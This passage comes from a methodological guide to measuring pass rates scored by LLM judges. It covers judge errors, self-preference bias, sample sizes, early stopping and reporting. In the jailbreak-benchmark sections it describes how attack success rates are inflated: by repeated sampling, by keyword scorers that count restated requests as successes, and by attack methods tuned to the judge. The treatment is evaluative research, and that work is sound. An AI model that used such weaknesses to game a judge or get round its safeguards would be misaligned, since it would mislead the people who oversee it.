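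Crayton found a milder case in the study of unsupported claims. The automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds) of 0.916 on 288 responses. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt, but with only 48 responses per kind, chance could explain that spread (p = 0.11). Crayton then compared the prompts on 300 matched cases. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. By the reference rater's labels, the difference was 2.3 points, so the scorer overstated it by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction.

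### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate comparable quantities. A medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, no matter how many patients took part. The second is that the rates must be valid measurements of those quantities, which depends on the judge and the test prompts.

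Prompts can fail this condition even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that another study had used as requests for forbidden political activity. They concluded that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

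### Unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The two percentages measured different things, because the new method's figure counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older method's counted a single response.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

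1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for getting around models' safeguards, gives the example of a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392, although no single attempt has become more effective.

The formula applies to one request at a time. If 10% of requests had a 10% chance of success per attempt and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but 90 attempts would succeed on only about 10% of requests. Converting a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how much the chance of success varies between requests.

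At higher pass rates, even one extra attempt can reverse a lead. If the team in the example let the baseline write two explanations per question and counted a question as passed when either reached the cutoff, the baseline's rate would rise from 55% to 1 − 0.45² = 80%, assuming the two attempts were independent. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, it would still reach 72%, more than the new method's 70% from one attempt.

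Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, if its mistakes were independent. A judge that looks accurate on single responses can therefore be unreliable when researchers keep only the best of many.

The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the new method. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. None succeeded when they sampled one response per request, but when they sampled 100, an LLM judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. When they read the responses informally by hand, the figure was about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on a different set of requests by sampling 50 responses to each unmodified request. The best of 17 attack methods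 in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge, so much of that method's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that method A succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while method B succeeded on 32% with one. When both had at most five, method A fell to 16% and method B rose to 66%. With 50 requests, sampling error can't plausibly explain such a large reversal. But the researchers also reduced method A's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not be the only cause.

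### When does changing the judge change the ranking?

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 requests, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The other two scorers were a trained classifier and an LLM judge that rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

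One class of attacks succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the LLM judge. It ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the LLM judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses it drew from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm.

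For another method, the classifier counted no responses as successes, while the LLM judge counted 37.3%, so one scorer wasn't simply stricter than the other. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from different definitions of success and how much from mistakes.

In other cases, changing the judge moves the rates but not the conclusions. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of safety filters, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had four judges from several providers score the same stored responses. In the condition with the most disagreement, success rates differed between judges by a factor of two to four, mainly because the judges scored partly completed answers differently. Every comparison still had the same direction and significance under all four judges. Similarly, when Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026)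 required a harmful verdict on all ten repeated evaluations instead of just one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points, but the order of the attack methods stayed the same.

Two differences may explain why the ranking stayed the same in one study but changed in the other. Zhang and colleagues compared the same models on the same requests under two conditions, so a strict judge was probably strict about both sets of responses, whereas the attack methods in the other study produced very different kinds of text. The effects that Zhang and colleagues measured were also large, from 24 to 63 points under their main judge wherever there was room for an effect. A judge can much more easily create or remove a 15-point lead.

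### Length and style

New instructions often change the length and tone of a text as well as its quality. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate original and altered answers from 1 to 10. Extra words that added no information raised the average score by 0.18 and 0.21 points with two of the judges but lowered it by 0.28 with the third. A fearful tone lowered it with all three, by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points.

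Small shifts like these can move outputs across the cutoff. In the bell-curve model of the invented data, a bonus of 0.2 points would raise the baseline's pass rate from 55% to about 60%. A bonus of 0.6 points would produce the entire lead of 15 percentage points.

A preference for longer texts isn't always an error. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons in a widely used set of preference votes. Longer answers may be more complete, or people may share the judge's bias toward length. Requiring both methods to write equally long explanations may remove a real advantage along with the bias.

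### Do judges favour their own model family?

A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure because that family's texts may really be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate this preference from real differences in quality. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own responses.

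Awuni and colleagues held the responses fixed and changed the judge. Each model family won a larger share of comparisons, with ties counting as half, when the judge came from the same family. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Taking human verdicts on quality into account hardly changed the estimate. A simpler comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, but that difference could partly reflect quality, because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

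Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, they assigned each word, or piece of a word, about twice the probability when the text came from that family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though the experiment can't establish that familiarity was the cause.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference in a task without generated text. Ten models each selected story elements from a fixed list, then judged all the selections without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for the selections' quality and each judge's harshness, the preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The estimate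 excludes two judges that barely varied their scores. The two studies' results are compatible if judges respond to familiar wording, because Chae and colleagues kept the wording the same for every model.

Judges of images and text may have the same problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every multimodal judge tested favoured its own outputs, and that in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge also favoured the other model's outputs. In the biology comparison, however, the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model, so a shared family doesn't guarantee leniency.

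Both methods in the invented example use the same model, so a judge's preference for that model's family would probably affect them similarly. Such a preference is a more serious concern when the methods use models from different companies. Even then, the team can't subtract 6.7 points from a lead in pass rates, because Awuni and colleagues measured choices between two responses, not scores against a cutoff.

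### Methods tuned to the judge

When a team uses the judge to choose among several versions of a method, the choice favors versions that scored well by luck and versions with features the judge overrates. Scoring the winner on a fresh sample removes the advantage from luck, but the same judge will overrate those features again.

Suppose the team tests ten variants that careful raters would find equally good. The judge passes 55% of their texts on average, and its long-run pass rates for the individual variants have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 60 texts each, sampling error adds 6.4 points, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 6.4²) = 8.1 points. The top scorer will get about 67.5% on average. On fresh texts it will fall to about 60%, five points above the average, although careful raters would find it no better than the others.

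There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. In one of Monteuuis and colleagues' set-ups, the same judge chose promising attempts and scored the final results. Making its choices more or less random changed the final success rate by up to 30 points, compared with at most 8 in their other set-ups, but they used only ten prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues disclose that their final LLM judge had also helped construct two of the eight attack methods. One of these had the highest success rate under that judge, 52.7%, but only 6.7% under the classifier, as one would expect if the method suited the judge. The other had a lower success rate under the judge (20.7%) than under the classifier (46%), so the experiment doesn't establish that the shared model caused either result.

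### Blind scoring and reference labels

The team should remove anything that reveals to the judge which method produced a text. Chae and colleagues described selections to ten judges as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten rated the same selections higher under the first description, by an average of 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

Blind scoring can't hide a model's style from the judge. Without using any generated text, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge may respond to similar patterns even if it can't tell which model produced them.

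Reference labels can reveal this kind of bias if they cover both methods. The raters shouldn't know which method wrote a text or what score the judge gave it. For the texts in the first table of this section, the new method leads by 15 points according to the judge and by zero according to the human raters. The 95% interval for the difference between these two leads runs from about 2 to 28 points, which is evidence that the judge favours the new method. The methods may still differ, because the interval for the lead according to the human raters runs from about −18 to +18 points.

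Smaller sets of labels often can't detect unequal errors. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates takes about 292 truly negative responses per condition. For a difference as large as the one between 2.6% and 33.3%, about 20 would be enough.

Correcting both methods' scores with labels from only one of them can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to both models in the biology test, using error rates estimated from only one. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but the correction increased its false deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with the Mistral judge, and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the Gemma judge. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

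### A second judge and equal attempts

If the team has saved its texts, it can have a second judge score them. That judge should come from another provider. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that models from one company share training data and tuning methods, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If the lead disappears under the second judge, the team's conclusion depends on the choice of judge, but the team still doesn't know which judge is right.

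Agreement between LLM judges is weaker evidence than it seems. In the biology comparison, judges from two different developers, Mistral and Google, agreed on the wrong order. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other LLM judges matched the wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

Giving two methods the same number of attempts doesn't always make the comparison fair. Both may produce five responses while one also makes many extra calls to other models to prepare its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend counting those calls separately and reporting success at several numbers of attempts. The team running the comparison also has to keep every response, because the best ones alone don't show how the methods would compare with fewer attempts.

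### Estimating judge and method effects together

Researchers can also estimate the effects of the method and the judge in a single statistical model. The UK AI Security Institute proposes this in *Skewed Score* (2025), using Bayesian generalised linear models. For pass-or-fail scores from human raters and an LLM judge, a simple version would be

log-odds of a pass = constant + method + grader + b × length + (method × grader)

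The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. They let the model add separate effects without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%. The grader term shows whether the LLM judge is more lenient than people overall, and b shows how the chance of passing changes with length. The last term shows whether the judge is especially lenient towards one method. According to the institute's summary, the approach can also account for which model wrote a response, and it gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

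The model can separate these effects only if the data distinguish them. With only one judge and no human labels, a result of 42 passes against 33 is equally consistent with both a better method scored by a fair judge and two equal methods scored by a biased judge. A second LLM judge would show where the two judges differ, but not a bias they share. If longer explanations really are clearer, adding a length term removes part of the improvement that the team wants to measure. The examples in *Skewed Score* all use simulated data, so they show how the model works when the correct answer is known, not how well it performs with 60 real texts per method.

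## How many trials are needed?

The number of trials needed depends on the claim. About 100 independent trials are enough to estimate one pass rate to within 10 percentage points. Reliably detecting one method's 15-point lead over another takes about 160 texts per method, and showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one text in a thousand takes about 3,000 texts.

### Estimating one pass rate

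The textbook margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the number of trials gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so a team that can't predict its pass rate should plan for that value.

| Margin of error | Trials at a rate of 50% | Trials at a rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 81 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 323 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 897 |

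If several texts answer the same question, the team has to multiply these numbers by the design effect. With the earlier value of 2.2, a margin of 10 points takes 214 texts instead of 97.

### Showing that a failure is rare

To claim with 95% confidence that the long-run failure rate is below L, the team needs enough trials to bring the chance of a clean result, (1 − L)ⁿ, down to 5%. For small L, this takes about 3/L trials, which is the earlier 3/n shortcut turned around and is known as the rule of three. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

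| Limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to choose its row and column in advance. If it plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A model whose failure rate is well below the limit can also fail the test. With a limit of 1% and 299 trials, a model that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through without a failure. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.07%. A team that expects a rate only slightly below the limit needs a larger test that allows several failures.

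If the judge catches 90% of failures, the team needs 3/(0.9 × L) trials, or about 333 for a limit of 1%. If the judge also flags 1% of acceptable texts, it will raise about three false alarms in 300 trials, so people have to check every flag.

Feng and colleagues' test accounts for false alarms, but extra human labels help it more than extra judge calls. In the earlier example, a model needed a true failure rate below about 6.8% to pass. By their formula, ten times as many judge verdicts would raise this limit only to 6.9%, while doubling the 180 human labels for acceptable responses would raise it to 7.5%.

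### Comparing two independent samples

For a comparison, the team has to choose the smallest lead it wants to detect and the power, which is the probability of detecting a lead of that size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The sample size follows from two requirements:

1. The two-proportion test is significant when the observed lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If p̄ is the average of the two pass rates, this threshold is 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n), with n texts per method.
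2. Observed leads scatter around the true lead δ with a standard error of √(V/n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). For 80% of them to exceed the threshold, δ must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it.

Together these give

δ = 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 × √(V/n)

and solving for n gives

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √V]²/δ²

For long-run rates of 70% and 55%, the bracketed term is 1.342 + 0.569 = 1.911. Its square is 3.65, and dividing by 0.15² gives 163 texts per method. With 60 per method, the power is only about 40%. The new method would need a true lead of about 24 percentage points over a 55% baseline to have 80% power with 60 texts per method.

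The table shows the number of texts per method for 80% power:

| Baseline rate | 5-point lead | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points | 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 686 | 199 | 100 | 62 | 43 |
| 30% | 1,377 | 356 | 163 | 93 | 61 |
| 55% | 1,534 | 376 | 163 | 89 | 54 |
| 70% | 1,251 | 294 | 121 | 62 | 36 |

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares how chatbots respond through their programming interfaces and ordinary chat pages. To plan their sample size, the researchers used a power calculation for a difference between 50% and 57%. It gave 796 observations per condition, the same as the formula above. They treated this as a rough guide because their observations were not independent, and used 1,000 different prompts in each part of the benchmark.

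Stronger claims need more texts. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number needed from 163 to 217 per method. To show that the lead is more than 5 points when the true lead is 15, the team needs about 360 texts per method, because only the 10 points above the threshold count. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number.

The smallest lead that would change the team's decision is a better choice for δ than the lead observed in a promising first experiment. Leads that attract attention tend to be overestimates, so an experiment planned around one would be too small. Even if the observed lead were exactly right, a barely significant lead is only 1.96 standard errors, and repeating the experiment with the same number of texts would give a significant result only half the time. For 80% power, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard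 errors, which would require more texts.

### How much pairing saves

If both methods answer the same questions, the sample size depends on d, the share of questions on which their verdicts differ:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]²/δ²

For a 15-point lead, this gives 85 shared questions if the methods disagree on 25% of them, as in the earlier split of 12 against 3, and 120 if they disagree on 35%, as in the split of 15 against 6. With 60 shared questions, the power would be about 65% at 25% disagreement and 50% at 35%, compared with 40% for independent samples. If the two methods' verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of questions and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

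Kotawala compared the two formulas on 40 comparisons between open-weight models across four benchmarks and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. For three of the comparisons, Kotawala drew many random samples of the recommended size from the real results, and the test was significant in 80% to 83% of them.

Kotawala also warns against the shortcut of multiplying an unpaired calculator's number per method by 1 minus the correlation between the methods' results. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 questions, but Kotawala reports that three common tools, including G\*Power, lead to 515, about half as many. The warning may not apply to every version or setting of these tools. The sycophancy study also used G\*Power, and its 796 is not too small by a factor of two. A team can check its calculator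 by entering 70% and 55%, which should give about 163 per method.

### How much the judge's errors add

With the earlier judge, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the 15-point lead shrinks to 10.5 points, so each method needs 328 texts instead of 163.

Judge errors multiply the true lead by q0 + q1 − 1. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so these errors multiply it by roughly 1/(q0 + q1 − 1)². That factor is 2.04 when q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.7, 4 when it is 0.5, and 11 when it is 0.3. Correcting the pass rate doesn't avoid this increase, because the variance of the corrected rate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* contains the same squared term.

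The rule is approximate because the judge's errors also change the variance of the pass rates. The lenient judges of programming feedback had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 25%, so the rule multiplies the number of texts needed by 23, to about 3,700. But such a judge would pass almost 90% of both methods' texts, and the variance is small at such a high pass rate, so the full formula gives 1,655. Both calculations assume that the judge has the same error rates for both methods.

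### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with money for 240 more judge calls can spend them on new questions, on more texts per question or on rescoring the texts it has. To compare these options, suppose that the pass rate is 70%, so that one verdict has a variance of 0.21. With the earlier within-prompt correlation of 0.3, differences between questions account for 0.063 of this. Judge noise accounts for 0.05, as for the more consistent judge, and differences between texts for the same question account for the remaining 0.097. With n questions, m texts per question and k calls per text,

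variance of the pass rate = 0.063/n + 0.097/(nm) + 0.05/(nmk)

| Design | Texts | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, one text each, one call | 60 | 60 | 5.9 points |
| 60 questions, one text each, five calls | 60 | 300 | 5.3 points |
| 60 questions, five texts each, one call | 300 | 300 | 3.9 points |
| 300 questions, one text each, one call | 300 | 300 | 2.6 points |

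Adding questions reduces all three terms. Adding texts per question reduces only the last two, so with 60 questions the standard error can't fall below 3.2 points. Repeating judge calls reduces only the last term, so with the same 60 questions the standard error can't fall below 5.2 points. None of these methods reduces judge bias.

Sampling more texts per question helps most when new questions are hard to write and the model's answers to the same question vary a lot. In Miller's example of 198 questions, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from about 13 points to about 7. Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if there is no randomness within questions. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the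 paired differences, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured similar variance components for mean scores on MT-Bench. Five models each answered 80 questions ten times and also served as the judges. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between answers to the same question was zero, so a second answer would have been little more useful than a second judge call. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was about 0.25 squared points on the ten-point scale.

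The choice of judge mattered far more. With one answer per question and one judge picked at random, differences in strictness between the judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's mean score. Adding questions doesn't reduce this part of the variance. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the texts, which takes no more calls than using one judge. With five calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of repetitions, while the rotation did so in 20%. In a comparison of two methods, each judge should score both methods' texts on the same questions, so that its strictness affects both equally.

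Rotating the judges doesn't remove errors they all share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier research in which such shared errors left a large panel with only a few effective votes.

If the team pays for repeated calls, it should give some texts more calls than others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) gave more calls to texts whose scores varied more, and needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives for the same worst-case error. They wanted an accurate score for every text, but for a pass rate, the calls are most useful on texts near the cutoff.

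### What human labels cost

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives how many human labels a study needs if the judge scores N texts and people label a random n of them. The formula can be rearranged as

1/n\* = ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n

Here n\* is the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge, and ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 labels and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge ratings, the study needs only 65 labels. More judge ratings would lower that number, but never below 200 × 0.3 = 60.

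For the invented comparison, the team wants the precision of 163 human labels per method, and its judge has a ρ² of 0.46. Saha and colleagues put a human judgment at $5 and a judge call at $0.01 or less. Suppose that generating a text costs another $0.02:

| Plan | Texts per method | Human labels per method | Cost for both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| People grade everything | 163 | 163 | $1,637 |
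| Judge scores all, people label some | 1,000 | 96 | $1,020 |
| Judge only | 328 | 0 | $20 |

The judge-only plan is cheap enough to run on more than 60 texts, but it can't show whether the judge favours one method. The mixed plan supports a claim about human verdicts and saves 38% compared with full human grading. That saving depends on ρ², which the team has estimated from only 40 labels, so the team should allow for some extra labels.

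The mixed plan is close to the cheapest possible combination. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that cost is lowest when the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the cost. Here the labels account for 92% of the variance and 94% of the cost. If their share of the variance were much larger than their share of the cost, the team would do better to buy more labels and fewer judge calls.

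Kim also considers labelling more texts of the kinds for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The largest reduction in the number of labels needed was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 for one kind of text and 0.1 for the other. When the values were 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%.

### Stopping early

Teams often check their results as they come in and stop once the lead is significant. Each check increases the probability of finding a false lead. If two methods are equally good and the team tests at five equally spaced points, it will find a significant difference at at least one of them about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a ranking of six equally accurate models with 200 checks. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

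Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. Their coverage holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) note in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

The team in the example might want to add 60 texts per method because its p-value of 0.09 was nearly significant. If it always did this after a non-significant first result and then tested all the texts together, its false-positive rate would be about 8%.

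Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, allow a few planned checks with stricter thresholds. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every check, which for five checks is p < 0.016. The O'Brien–Fleming version uses a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) reports that about 61% of published group-sequential trials use O'Brien–Fleming or a close relative.

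*Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) lists the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for four checks and a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5% as 0.00003, 0.0021, 0.0097 and 0.0215. This design needs at most 51.1 observations where a fixed one needs 50, so the option to stop early raises the maximum sample size by only about 2%. For the invented comparison, the maximum would rise from 163 to about 167 texts per method.

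Anytime-valid methods let the team check the results after every trial and stop whenever it likes. Khosravi and Huo explain them through an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on each question. With a fraction of 0.5, the money grows by half if only the new method passes, halves if only the baseline passes, and otherwise stays the same. If the new method is no better, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The team can therefore claim a lead as soon as the gambler has 20 units.

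Nobody knows the best fraction in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with fractions from 0.03 to 0.5. For the split of 12 questions against 3, the gamblers would finish with an average of 5.6 units, far below the 20 they need, even though this lead is significant under the ordinary paired test. Kotawala estimates that an anytime-valid test on a benchmark of 12,032 questions needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test. A group-sequential design is usually the better choice for a team that can schedule its checks.

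A team that only wants to estimate a rate can stop when the interval is narrow enough, whichever method is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this with Bayesian intervals. In three tests with pass-or-fail scores, it would have cut the number of planned trials by 59% to 84% and changed the estimates by an average of 0.6 points. The original plans were generous, with about 200 questions asked ten times each. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times as wide as it is, because stopping too soon could miss a rare success.

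### When 60 trials are enough

Sixty texts per method are plenty when the expected difference is large, as in Bloom's test of odd traits, and are enough for many screening decisions. If the team has to choose between two sets of instructions and has no reason to prefer either, it can pick the one with more passes. With true rates of 70% and 55%, it will pick the better one about 95% of the time, although the difference will be significant in only 40% of experiments. With a true lead of 5 points, it will still pick correctly about 70% of the time, and a wrong choice will lower the true pass rate by only 5 points. The team should estimate the winner's pass rate from new texts.

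Finally, 60 trials can show that a behaviour occurs at all. If a model does something harmful in 5% of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 60 trials is about 95%. One case is enough to show that the behaviour occurs, provided someone has read the flagged conversation and confirmed it.

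## What should a report of such a percentage contain?

A reader can't tell from the figures 70% and 55% how many texts the team scored, what counted as a pass, or how many other versions the team tried. A full report of the invented comparison needs only a two-sentence summary and one table.

### A model report

The summary could read: "A judge model gave a score of at least 7 out of 10 to 42 of 60 explanations written with the new instructions and 33 of 60 written with the old ones. The samples are too small to show which instructions are better."

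The table assumes separate questions for each method, and its last column gives what readers can't work out if the item is missing.

| Item | Entry in the report | Unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates | New: 42 of 60, 70% (95% interval 57% to 80%). Old: 33 of 60, 55% (42% to 67%) | How far each rate could be from its long-run value |
| Difference | 15 points (95% interval −2 to 31), Newcombe's method | Whether chance could explain the lead |
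| Questions and texts | 120 questions from one list, split at random between the methods, one text per question | How many trials are independent, and which test applies |
| Writing model | Model A, version and settings, both sets of instructions in full | Which system produced the texts |
| Judge | Model J, version of October 1, 2026, called on October 12 at temperature 1, full prompt and rubric, no information about the method | Whether another team could repeat the scoring |
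| Calls per text | One. A second call on the new method's texts changed 6 of 60 verdicts, but the rates use only the first | How noisy the judge is, and whether "60" means texts or calls |
| Scale and cutoff | Whole numbers from 1 to 10. A 7 passes because the rubric defines it as clear enough to publish. The team fixed this before generating any texts | Whether the team picked the cutoff with the largest lead |
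| Texts at each score from 3 to 10 | New: 0, 3, 6, 9, 16, 18, 7, 1. Old: 2, 4, 8, 13, 11, 13, 8, 1 | What the lead would be at another cutoff |
| Reference labels | On 40 other texts, the judge passed 18 of the 20 that people passed and failed 16 of the 20 that people failed. Too few to compare its errors on the two methods | How far the judge's rate could be from the human one |
| Exclusions and retries | No exclusions. One judge reply contained no score, so the team repeated the call | Whether some failures are missing from the total |
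| Variants tried | Ten versions of the new instructions, tested on other questions with the same judge. Only the best one entered this comparison | Whether the result is the luckiest of many |
| Sample size | 60 per method, fixed in advance, with no earlier checks | Whether the team stopped when it was ahead |

A judge's name alone may not identify it, because a provider can change the model behind the name. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) therefore lists the provider's identifier and the access date for each closed judge model. The exact model matters because judges differ, as Yagubyan's two judges did when they agreed only 76% of the time.

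The report needs separate counts of the reference labels for passing and failing texts. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' long-term memory, had people label 300 answers and found that its judge was right about 92.67% of them, which leaves 22 errors. These errors could shift the judge's pass rate by up to seven points if they all go in the same direction, or they could cancel out. The paper prints the table of judge verdicts against human labels, so readers can see which case applies. But all 300 answers came from one model, so the table can't show whether the judge treats other models' answers the same way.

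With separate counts, readers can also apply the correction from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* themselves.

Exclusions can change the rate by several points. Suppose the team had generated 66 texts with the new instructions and dropped six because the judge returned no score. It would still report 42 of 60, or 70%. The rate would be 64% if the six counted as fails and 73% if they counted as passes.

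The team can also publish a file with one row per text, containing the question, the method, the text, the judge's full reply and the score. Readers could then try other cutoffs, group the results by question or score the texts with another judge.

### The same claim at three strengths

A typical paper might state the result as "Our method succeeds 70% of the time, against 55%." This wording treats the judge's verdict as success and the observed rate as the long-run rate. "70% of the time" is also ambiguous, because the method could have a 70% chance on every question, or it could always succeed on 70% of questions and always fail on the rest. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can fix failures on an identifiable set of tasks much more easily than unpredictable failures. With only one text per question, the team can't tell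 which kind of failure it has.

The team's evidence determines what it can claim. The three versions below correspond to the descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish.

With the data in the table, the team can write: "The judge passed 42 of 60 explanations written with the new set of instructions and 33 of 60 written with the old set. The difference is 15 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 31), so either set could have the higher pass rate in the long run."

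Suppose instead that the team had tested both methods on the same 60 questions, and that 12 passed only with the new instructions and 3 only with the old ones. The team could write: "The new instructions have a higher pass rate under this judge (42 against 33 of 60 shared questions). We expect a higher pass rate on similar questions too, but the difference could be as small as 3 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 27)."

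A claim about clarity itself needs human verdicts on both methods. If lay readers graded 200 texts per method and passed 140 and 110, the team could write: "Lay readers who did not know which instructions produced each text found 70% of explanations clear with the new instructions and 55% with the old ones. For questions of this kind, the new instructions increase the share of clear explanations by about 15 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 24)." If the team had set a minimum worthwhile lead of 5 points in advance, it could add that the lead exceeds this minimum.

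### Rounding

A pass rate from 60 trials needs no decimals, and neither do the ends of its interval. Each text changes the rate by 1.7 points, so the possible rates near 70% are 68.3%, 70.0% and 71.7%, and a whole percentage is enough to identify the count. Writing "71.7%" instead of "72%" suggests precision to a tenth of a point when the margin of error is more than 11 points.

The team should calculate the difference between two pass rates before rounding them. If 41 and 34 of 60 texts pass, the rates round to 68% and 57%, and subtracting these gives a lead of 11 points. The actual lead is seven texts, or 12 points.

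The decimals in a published percentage can help readers check the number of trials. A rate of 71.0% can't come from 60 texts with one verdict each, because that would require 42.6 passes. The researchers may have excluded some texts, averaged several runs or made a mistake.

### Recovering an interval from a published percentage

If a paper gives only a percentage and the number of trials, a reader can reconstruct the interval in two steps. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* uses the example of a model that succeeds on 83% of 100 questions:

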